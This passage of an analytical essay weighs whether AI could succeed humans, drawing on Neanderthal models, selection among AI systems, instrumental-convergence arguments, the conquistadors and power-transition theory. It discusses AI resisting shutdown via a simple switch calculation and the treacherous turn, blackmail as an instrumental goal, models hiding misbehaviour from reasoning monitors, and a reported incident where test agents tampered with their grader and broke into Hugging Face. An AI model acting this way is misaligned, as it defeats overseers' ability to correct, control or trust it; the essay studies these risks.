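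The number of modern human bands in Europe therefore rises and falls by chance. If it falls to zero, another group eventually arrives from Africa. If the number of Neanderthal bands falls to zero, it stays there, because none are left anywhere else. Modern humans can therefore die out in Europe many times and still end up replacing the Neanderthals.

An arriving group gets the vacant place with probability 1/*B*, and its descendants then spread through the whole region with probability of about 1/*B*. So roughly one arrival in *B*² leads to replacement. If there are 100 bands and a group arrives every ten steps, replacement takes about

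10 × 100² = 100,000 steps

on average, by which time each territory has changed hands about a thousand times.

To compare the model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman measured how long both species each made up at least a tenth of the simulated population. They ran 500 simulations for each number of bands and rejected the model if the real overlap, which they took to be 12,000 years, was among the shortest 5 percent of the simulated overlaps. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model passes if territories change hands more than once in about 500 years. Among recent traditional societies, one group has a 2 to 30 percent chance of replacing another in each generation, or once in roughly 80 to 1,250 years, but these societies are mostly settled farmers in much larger groups.

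This test leaves out the long wait before the overlap. If a territory changed hands once a century, a thousand changes would take 100,000 years. That is not impossible, since modern humans had reached the Levant by 120,000 years ago, and more frequent arrivals would shorten the wait. The model also passes partly because its quantities are so poorly known. Estimates of the Neanderthal population, for example, range from 5,000 to 70,000. Kolodny and Feldman present their model as a baseline that other explanations have to beat, and they do not claim that the two species were equal.

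If Neanderthals could also migrate to Africa, either species might win, but the one from the larger region is the favourite. If bands in both regions are equally likely to send out migrants, its odds of winning are roughly the square of the ratio between the two populations, so a species with three times as many bands wins about nine times in ten. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, Neanderthals had an even chance only if each of their bands was about 100 times as likely to send migrants as an African band.

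An advantage also matters less in a small population, where chance has more influence. Selection has little effect when the population size multiplied by the advantage is around 1 or less, so an advantage of 0.1 percent would hardly matter among 1,000 people. Neanderthals could therefore have been slightly better suited to Europe than the newcomers and still have disappeared.

If a clear advantage caused the replacement, modern humans would have spread almost steadily once they were past very small numbers, but if it was luck alone, they would in some cases have become fairly common and then declined. There are signs of such early episodes, including modern human genes that entered a Neanderthal population about 100,000 years ago. But early arrivals could also have failed because they lacked something that later ones had, which would fit Hallett and colleagues' finding that people in Africa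 began to live in a wider range of habitats only about 70,000 years ago.

The usual evidence that modern humans had an advantage is the richer art and more complex tools that appeared in Europe around the time they replaced Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that these may have resulted from modern humans' expansion and their contact with Neanderthals. Before the replacement, Neanderthal and modern human tools in the Levant were indistinguishable. The full range of new behaviour took another 10,000 to 20,000 years to appear in most of Siberia, East Asia and Australia, so modern humans evidently spread a long way without it.

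The neutral model does not explain why Africa had more people or why they kept moving north. Better tools or organization could be part of the reason, as could a more favorable climate. Even if the larger population decided the outcome, greater ability may have helped make it larger.

### Small groups and mixed descendants

Neanderthals might have died out even if no one had arrived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) describes one such explanation, published in 2019 by Krist Vaesen, a critic of Henrich's population model, and colleagues. It relies on the problems of small, isolated populations, in which close relatives have children together and inherited defects become more common. People also struggle to find partners (an Allee effect), and births, deaths and the balance of the sexes vary more by chance. In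 a band with five children, for example, the chance that all are of the same sex is 1 in 16, but with 20 children it is about 1 in 500,000. Each of these problems can shrink the population and so worsen the others, until the population can no longer recover.

Neanderthals probably lived in small groups for most of their history, so small numbers alone do not explain why they vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Modern humans could have made the difference by taking land or cutting Neanderthal groups off from one another, without being better at anything.

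Amadei and colleagues propose that Neanderthals disappeared largely by interbreeding. In their model, Neanderthal tribes stay the same size, and in each round of immigration modern humans replace a small fraction, *x*, of the breeding adults. Everyone then has children together, and no gene gives its carriers an advantage. After *n* rounds, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's gene variants is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ.

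Suppose that two modern humans join every 30 breeding adults in each round, which makes *x* about 6.7 percent. Half of the Neanderthal variants are gone after ten rounds. After 77 rounds, or about 11,500 years at one round every 150 years, 99 percent of people have two modern human copies of any given gene. For a replacement to take 10,000 to 30,000 years, *x* must be between 0.8 and 8 percent, depending on how often newcomers arrive. The model assumes an unlimited supply of modern humans whose own genes are not diluted by Neanderthal ones, so the Neanderthal share can only shrink.

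Ancient DNA fits this model poorly. A Neanderthal who lived about 40,000 years ago at Vindija, in Croatia, had about 2 percent modern human ancestry, less than a Neanderthal who had lived in the Altai mountains some 80,000 years earlier. Even at the lowest rate in that range, three rounds of immigration would bring in more than 2 percent. Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was uneven and that the last recognizable Neanderthals belonged to isolated groups. They may be right, but then the late Neanderthals whose DNA researchers can study are all exceptions to the model and can hardly support it.

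Interbreeding can also have the opposite result, in which the newcomers take the land but most of the incumbents' genes survive. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, simulated such an expansion on a map of 400 squares, each with room for 20 archaic humans or 40 newcomers. With this advantage in density, the newcomers took over every square. But at the advancing edge, a few newcomers lived among many locals, and some had children with them. Their mixed descendants multiplied quickly and moved into the next square, where they mixed with the locals again. By the end, usually only a small fraction of the newcomers' original genes was left.

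Reich uses the simulation to explain where Neanderthals came from. He suggests that relatives of modern humans brought a new method of making stone tools into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, and that Neanderthals descended from these newcomers but got about 95 percent of their genes from the earlier inhabitants. The paper is a preprint and is meant only to show that such a history is possible. When the expansion follows the male line, the simulation reproduces Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, only if the newcomers' version gave an advantage of at least about 5 percent. No experiment has confirmed such an advantage. If Reich is right, the change in tools would look like a nearly complete replacement, even though most of the genome changed very little.

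### Culture and population growing together

An advantage may also develop during the expansion. The model in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* gives archaic and modern humans the same birth rates, mobility and capacity to learn. In both groups, population size and skill reinforce each other. The only difference is that modern humans start as a dense, skilled population and archaic humans as a sparse, unskilled one.

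In the main example, a square kilometre supports 20 people without the skills and 50 with them. These densities are only illustrative, and the ratio between them is what matters. Each member of the other species adds half as much crowding as a member of one's own. When the first modern humans arrive, the 20 archaic humans crowd them only as much as 10 modern humans would, so the newcomers have room. The two species then live side by side at about 13 each. When the skilled population arrives later, its 50 people crowd the archaic humans as much as 25 of their own kind would. That is more than the 20 the land can support, so the archaic humans die out.

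With plausible rates of growth and movement, the first wave of modern humans advances at almost 1 kilometre a year and the dense population at about 0.2. The first wave would reach a place 3,000 kilometres away after about 3,100 years and the dense population after about 14,700, so the two species would coexist there for more than 11,000 years. That is close to common estimates of the real overlap, but the match is weak evidence because the inputs are so uncertain.

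Because the two species have the same abilities in this model, archaic humans would have won if they had become numerous and skilled first. Their long occupation of Europe did not protect them because the outcome depended on which species reached the higher density first. The dense population can also stop advancing where a narrow corridor opens into wide country, because people spread out and their density may drop too low to maintain their skills. In the example, a corridor less than about 30 kilometres wide stops the advance. This may have happened with a type of small stone blade made in the Levant, which spread into Sinai but not into north-eastern Africa.

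The evidence is not yet enough to choose between these explanations, and different ones may be true of different regions. Still, the explanations weaken the assumption that a successor must be more capable than the incumbent. In three of the models, the newcomers had no inborn advantage and replaced the Neanderthals through steady arrivals, interbreeding or an early lead in numbers and skills. In the inequality *S* − *H* > *P*, the protection *P* can wear away while *S* and *H* remain equal.

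Neanderthals are a limited comparison for people today because they could not count arrivals across a continent over hundreds of generations or stop them at their source.

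## Whether AI or another successor would compete with humans for control

Unlike Neanderthals, people today can see a possible successor coming, and in most cases they would have to build it themselves. Ngo defends the argument but is least confident in the claim that the successor would compete with humans. A successor could be far more capable than humans and still have no use for anything they possess.

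### The candidates and their pace

The possible successors are another evolved species, enhanced humans, brain emulations and AI, and they could emerge at very different speeds. Nobody needs to plan for another evolved species, because evolution is far too slow and humans leave little room for a rival.

Enhanced humans could arrive sooner, but would still take a long time. Suppose the parents of each generation had IQs one standard deviation above their own generation's average, which is far stronger selection than any society practises. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a rise of 7.5 IQ points every 25 to 30 years. Gene editing might be faster, but only if geneticists knew which variants to edit, and their estimates for cognitive traits are still unreliable. Enhanced humans would also be the children of present humans and would inherit much of their property and power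 in the ordinary way.

A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to think as the original brain did. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record everything a neuron does. If emulation ever works, the emulations will compete with humans for control, because they will have human ambitions from the start.

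AI changes much faster than any of these. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. That is 25 to 120 generations of AI for each human generation.

### What AI could do by 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Its first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

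A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the systems reached 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long. Most of the tasks were also software problems with a clear test of success and no other people involved, so success on them doesn't necessarily mean that a system could do a day's work as a manager.

More recent results show a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Heylighen (2026) accepts in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI has achieved impressive results in mathematics, but cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents did much worse on open-ended research. Those agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished research projects. They did all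 the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and neither provides much evidence about persuading, organizing or owning things, on which control also depends.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI could come to compete with humans even if no developer intended it, because natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

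Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will probably be many systems rather than one. Developers usually build new systems by modifying old ones, and even those who start from scratch reuse data and designs that worked before. Customers drop products that perform badly, and rivals copy the ones that sell. He compares this to web browsers. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for years, but users left as it fell behind, and Microsoft based the replacement on the technology used in Chrome, its main rival.

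Resemblance between generations is the least certain of the conditions. An advanced system might design a successor that has very little in common with it, and traits that are not passed on cannot accumulate. Hendrycks replies that rapid development only packs many small steps into a short time. That may be right if the steps stay small, but it does not cover a complete redesign.

Some kind of selection among AI systems is still very likely. Which traits it will favour is harder to predict, but Hendrycks expects selfish ones, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends or feels. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner, so a male that was kind to all cubs would leave fewer of his own.

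In his main example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The agents with looser instructions have more options, so they usually perform better, and other companies must adopt the same approach or lose business. Agents that merely appear useful, or that persuade their owners to remove an off switch, could spread in the same way.

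This definition of selfishness is broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survel that Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, includes AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. Accounting software cheap enough that firms stop hiring bookkeepers would also count as selfish, but it does not compete for control of anything. So even if selection favours selfishness in this sense, it may not favour a struggle for power.

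Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a trait. If copies are exactly like their originals, the average value of a trait changes in one generation by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

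Suppose half of all agents cheat, and *z* is 1 for cheating agents and 0 for honest ones. If companies make 1.2 copies of each cheating agent for every copy of an honest one, the covariance is 0.05 and *w̄* is 1.1. The share of cheating agents then rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent in one generation, and to 86 percent in ten. If courts and customers punish cheating enough that companies make only 0.9 copies of each cheating agent for every copy of an honest one, the share falls to about 26 percent in ten generations. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on who makes the copies and what they reward.

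### Domestication

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), a reply to Hendrycks, compares the evolution of AI to domestication because, for now, people make the copies of AI systems. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. Farmers who bred from their calmest cattle ended up with docile herds, and people who choose AI systems can likewise favour obedience and harmlessness. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) argues that the crucial thing to know about a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection.

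This is a good reply to the claim that competition between companies must produce selfish machines. It works less well where buyers can't see what they are selecting. Because buyers liked short faces, breeders produced some dogs that struggle to breathe. Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI systems spread by being useful to people, but notes that this favours flattery. He links chatbots that encouraged users' unhealthy beliefs to cases of psychosis and suicide. Some buyers also want aggression. People have bred dogs for fighting, and armies will want AI systems that can defeat an enemy.

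Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems could go feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing directly with one another. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous, so they disagree with him mostly about whether people will keep choosing which systems to copy. That depends partly on how much work and how many decisions people hand over to AI.

### Competition without an evolved drive

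In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social primates, and that intelligence alone does not produce this desire. In their view, a machine that never had to struggle for survival would have no reason to develop it.

But a machine might compete with humans without any such wish. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that a sufficiently capable system would seek resources and its own continued operation as instrumental goals, because both help with almost any aim. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes Russell's summary, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." On this view, humans would be obstacles because they own resources the machine could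 use and can turn it off.

LeCun and Russell publicly debated in 2019 whether AI would compete with humans for control. LeCun thought that designers could correct a machine's objectives once they saw it misbehave. Russell worried that a capable machine would have a reason to stop them, because the correction would interfere with the objectives it already had.

How strong that reason is depends on the task. Suppose that a system aims only to finish its job, and that people will otherwise switch it off first with probability *q*. If it tries to disable the switch, people catch it and switch it off with probability *d*, and if they don't catch it, it finishes. Its chance of finishing is 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *d* if it interferes, so interfering pays only if

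*d* < *q*.

A robot that fetches coffee is unlikely to be switched off during the few minutes it is away, so its *q* is close to zero and it should leave the switch alone. A system with the job of increasing a company's profits for twenty years will almost certainly face replacement, so its *q* is close to 1. A more capable system is harder to catch, so its *d* is lower. A system could therefore behave perfectly for years and then resist people as soon as it was able to, without any change in its aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal with humans only until it could take over.

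The calculation assumes that the system compares plans by their long-run results, and it ignores any preference the system might have about the switch itself. Designers could try to limit the system to short tasks or give it a strong aversion to interfering with the switch. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the instrumental argument "weak and speculative", and the Quillette essay objects that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

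The domestication reply does not remove the problem, because even a docile AI that sincerely pursued its owner's aims would have a use for money and computing power, and would do better if nobody interrupted it. Selection by users could make this worse, because people prefer agents that finish long jobs despite obstacles. Zador and LeCun's argument has the same gap, since an AI with no love of power would still find power useful.

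### Whether AI has goals of its own

Heylighen makes the most detailed case that AI would not compete with humans. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and evolution has equipped them with signals such as pain, hunger and the taste of bitter food to keep them out of danger. AI systems do not maintain themselves this way. If the power fails, an AI system stops until the data centre's staff restore it. Its goals come from its users. This supports Zador and LeCun, but a goal that comes from a user can still require resources.

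He also objects to the instrumental argument itself, saying that no agent could do the computation it requires. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them, and it needs values to decide which ones matter.

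Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn what matters from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they learn human values from it too. His example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A language model asked to maximize paperclip production, Heylighen says, would plan machinery and materials and would not consider using human flesh. A system that did pursue paperclips above everything else would have to work out how to deal with every possible obstacle, including termites and sunspots, and would never finish.

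The numbers are correct, but they don't support such a strong conclusion. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves and still beat every human player. Similarly, a system doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to detect that someone is about to switch it off. People can't calculate the best route to wealth or power either, but some still become rich or powerful.

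Human writing is also a mixed source of values. Heylighen notes that history is full of coups and poisonings, and language models learn from accounts of them. He allows that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, though he thinks developers can prevent such obvious cases through training. Blackmail of this kind is the sort of instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

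Heylighen weakens the extreme version of the argument, in which a single goal overrides everything else. A system with many learned values has reasons to hold back as well as to continue. But he adds that the harder developers push a system to maximize one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes. He therefore does not refute a moderate version of the instrumental argument.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

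An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about that version. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. It concluded that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

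The agents went far beyond their authority as a step towards another goal, although nobody had bred them to fight rivals for food or mates. This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that a language model's human values will by default keep it to acceptable steps. The agents were also not easy to catch. OpenAI realized only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

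The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want control. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to understand how one test was scored, which is very different from planning to keep running afterwards or to keep control of the computers they had entered. The test also called for hacking, so breaking into a company was much closer to the assignment than it would be for an agent that books flights.

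Researchers also have to infer motives from what agents write, which may not reflect what caused the agents' behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. An agent's failure to mention power is therefore poor evidence that it isn't seeking power.

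The narrow motive is only partly reassuring, because an agent can do great damage while pursuing a narrow goal. A longer task would give agents more time and more reason to acquire things people also need.

### A newcomer built for the human niche

Many species coexist, sometimes to their mutual benefit. Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a better comparison for AI than predators and their prey. Predators depend on their prey and fill a different niche, whereas AI companies design their systems to do what humans do. When an invader has a large advantage over a native species, the native species usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives.

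AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares an AGI that escapes, or that its developer releases for anyone to copy, to cane toads, zebra mussels and kudzu, which multiplied in places with few defences against them. Safety training would not hold such a system back for long, because users can undo that training. Removing the safeguards from Llama 2, a model Meta released, cost about $200 in server fees. The essay predicts that a released AGI would improve and copy itself until it became a "successor species".

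In terms of the invasion rule, the comparison amounts to a claim that niche overlap is high. That is plausible for work, but less so for physical resources, since AI systems need electricity, chips and some land, while people need food, water and much more land. The overlap could grow if machines became numerous enough to need a large part of the world's energy. High overlap would not necessarily favour the newcomer, however, since overlap above 1 protects whoever came first.

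The comparison also fails because cane toads feed themselves and reproduce without help, whereas AI systems still depend on people to build chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. For now they are more like the ragwort *Senecio*, because people keep supplying them and making room for them. Lo and Zhao model how far humans can rely on this dependence.

### When dependence on humans protects them

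Butler thought machines would have reason to treat people kindly as long as they needed them. Lo and Zhao show that this need is not enough, because people also have to reward the machines that treat them well.

Lo and Zhao's model divides AI systems into lineages, such as families of models that share software and infrastructure. In each generation, a system either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies of its own kind. They call the helpful behaviour aligned, whatever the system's aims. With probability *p* in each generation, a shock such as a software failure hits the whole lineage. People then restore helpful systems with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people tell the two apart. Lineages may also be able to restore themselves to some extent.

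Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it works like insurance against shocks. If people offer restoration and no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. The letter *a* stands for the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the capacity of people to restore it.

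If there is a 5 percent chance of a shock, a 10 percent penalty for helping, and people are right 95 percent of the time, a lineage that can't restore itself at all (*a* = 0) grows fastest when about 45 percent of its behaviour is helpful. That share falls to 24 percent at *a* = 0.2 and to zero from about *a* = 0.42. Natural selection can thus eliminate helpful behaviour while people are still more than twice as good at restoring AI as AI is at restoring itself.

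If people restored all systems equally, helping would put systems at a disadvantage to selfish ones, and selection would eliminate the helpful ones. This would happen even if helpful AI made people richer and better able to maintain machines, because the selfish systems would gain just as much.

Helping can also lose its advantage as the number of AI systems grows. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each system's portion shrinks as the population grows, so *a* rises. In the same example, if *a* starts at 0.05, the best helpful share is 39 percent. When the AI population has quadrupled, *a* is 0.2 and the best share is 24 percent. At about eight and a half times the original population, helping no longer has an advantage, even though the technology and people's judgement have not changed.

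This loss is permanent if AI systems can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks reduce their numbers, and helpful behaviour may return. The dilution also depends on the kind of repair a system needs, because a technician can fix only so many machines a day, while one software patch can restore every copy that uses it.

Humans can undermine the arrangement by free riding. Telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes effort, and people who don't bother still enjoy most of the benefits. If the benefits are entirely shared, careful people do worse than careless ones and become rarer until nobody checks. If careful people get some private benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it from the start, because a few of them would not change AI behaviour enough to make their effort worthwhile.

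In the model, carelessness spreads because careless people have more surviving children, a process that would take centuries. Companies are a more immediate concern, since one that skips expensive safety tests can gain on its rivals within months. Governments could prevent this by requiring the tests or paying for them out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model omits such institutions.

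Even if some AI activity remains helpful, there may be too little of it for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity speeds up human population growth, that selfish activity slows it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If helpful activity does twice as much good as the same amount of selfish activity does harm, and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least a third of AI activity must be helpful for humans to survive in the long run. In the example, the share falls below a third once *a* passes about 0.11, when the AI population is little more than double its starting size. AI systems would still do a good deal for people, but the human population would shrink towards zero if AI could outgrow it without human help.

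In the model, if AI can't restore itself at all, the human population never dwindles to nothing. As people become fewer, they repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population and the pressure on people eases. Butler's machines couldn't restore themselves either. But the model tracks the number of people, not their influence, and a large human population could still have lost control.

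Luck can decide the cases in between. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, using a model in which a larger human population could do more restoration. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52 percent of them. Early shocks helped humans by holding AI back while the human population grew.

The model assumes that selfish activity is harmful, so it can't show that AI would compete with humans. It shows how competition among AI systems could hurt people if that assumption is true. Nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *a*, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The systems in the model also can't plan ahead, whereas a capable AI might help people while it needed them and prepare for when it no longer did.

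People can also restrict the copying of systems they judge to be selfish, which is more direct than selective repair. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent, and people misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. With a smaller penalty, selfish systems grow faster, and with a larger one, helpful systems lose so many copies to mistaken penalties that those faking helpfulness grow faster. More accurate judgement widens this range, but harsher penalties do not.

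The effect of such restrictions can also disappear quickly once people lift them. If people then restored all systems alike, and helping reduced the number of fully helpful systems relative to selfish ones by 5 percent each AI generation, that relative number would fall to about 8 percent of its former level in 50 AI generations, assumed here to equal one human generation.

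## How power has passed between human groups and from rulers to their agents

Human groups have often taken control from one another, and these contests are far better documented than the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Both sides had much the same minds, so greater intelligence is unlikely to explain who won. Some winners were small forces from outside, some were states that had outgrown an older power, and some were servants who took over from their rulers. An AI could conceivably gain control in any of these ways.

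### Conquest by a small force

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that a small force can quickly take over a large part of the world, even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better than its opponents'.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies,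 and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, captured him there and gave orders through him. The Spaniards later ruled through puppet rulers, one of whom rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because he failed to take Aden that year.

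Technology is part of the explanation. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did, although Portuguese ships and armour were probably better. But Kokotajlo may underrate horses. European infantry took centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge, and the Aztecs and Incas had only a few years. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that steel armour and horses had mattered more to Cortés than guns, but gave his exact ranking only a 20 percent chance of being right.

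Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, argued that disease mattered far more than technology or strategy. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, and that Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Africa is an imperfect comparison, though, because malaria killed so many Europeans there.

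Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and limited his claim to times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from epidemics but captured ports rather than empires. Cortés's campaign fits Barnett's view better than Kokotajlo allows, since the Aztecs drove Cortés out before smallpox reached their capital and lost to him afterwards. But Cortés also gained most of his allies between his expulsion and his victory, so nobody can separate their effect from that of smallpox.

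Cortés's Indigenous allies made up about 99 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. Many of the soldiers came from Tlaxcala, whose people saw the conquest as a war against an old enemy, fought with Spanish help. Accounts of a few superior Europeans outwitting credulous natives rely heavily on what the conquerors wrote. According to Gardiner in *The Aztec Empire*, the conquerors portrayed the conquest as a just war and the natives as childlike to excuse their brutality. Most historians now reject the legend that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god.

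A small newcomer can decide a large war by allying with one side. If two local blocs have strengths of 100 and 95, a newcomer with a strength of 10 can tip the balance by joining the weaker bloc, even though it has less than 5 percent of the total strength. So if humans fail to act together, human ability *H* in the inequality *S* − *H* > *P* is much lower than the sum of what all humans could do.

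This doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. Kokotajlo credits experience, among other things. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for about a century. The Spaniards also kept receiving settlers and soldiers by sea while epidemics continued to kill their allies.

Kokotajlo infers from the conquistadors that an AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity by itself. It could advise one human faction, help that faction win and end up as the real ruler. This part of the comparison holds, because people are divided and already compete with one another using AI. The comparison is weaker on experience, since no AI has ever taken over a country. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but the conquistadors don't provide evidence for that, because they were not more intelligent than their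 opponents.

The conquistadors also had the advantage of surprise. The Inca emperor knew nothing of what Cortés had done to the Aztec emperor. People, however, have been writing about treacherous machines for generations, and incumbents with warning and time to prepare can do much better. Japan faced far stronger Western navies in the 1850s. It copied Western weapons and industry and kept its independence, although its own government fell in the process.

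British colonists in Australia seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, compares a future AI to these colonists and presents their conduct as an example of how a more intelligent group might treat a less intelligent one. The case is better evidence of how badly a group can fare when newcomers want its land and have little need of its cooperation, since the British were not more intelligent than the people they displaced.

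### A rising power overtaking an established one

Cortés succeeded with a tiny fraction of his opponents' strength, but theories of rivalry between great powers usually hold that the danger is greatest when the rivals are nearly equal. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in 1958, holds that the strongest country shapes the international order to suit itself and its friends. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, he explains that challengers are usually countries that grew strong after others had divided up the benefits. War is most likely when such a country is dissatisfied and has nearly caught up. A satisfied country can overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States did when its economy overtook Britain's in the late 1870s.

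The theory is less clear about when the war should come. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on the subject, traces how the prediction changed. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up. In 1980 he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacked after overtaking the leader. By 2000, researchers in the same tradition counted two countries as equals once the challenger had 80 percent of the leader's power, and some evidence suggested that the danger of war was greatest just before the challenger overtook the leader.

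Jack Levy, one of the reviewers, finds an early attack puzzling, since a challenger that is still weaker will probably lose and would do better to wait. But a declining leader has a reason to strike while it can still win. Researchers have also not agreed on how to measure a challenger's satisfaction, though they have tried comparing countries' alliances and borrowing costs. Without a good measure, it is easy to decide after a peaceful transition that the challenger must have been satisfied.

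Graham Allison of Harvard popularized a simpler version of the idea as Thucydides's Trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), which Allison's project compiled, lists 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

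The main criticism is of how the cases were chosen. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the team looked for rivalries that leading historians had described, and argues that there is no selection bias because the team aimed to include every case. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, disagrees, and also objects to unclear definitions and missing variables. Historians probably pay more attention to rivalries that ended in war. If they had overlooked 14 peaceful transitions, the share ending in war would be 12 out of 30, or 40 percent instead of 75. A replication study at New York University similarly found that the project never defined "rising power" and "ruling power" in measurable terms.

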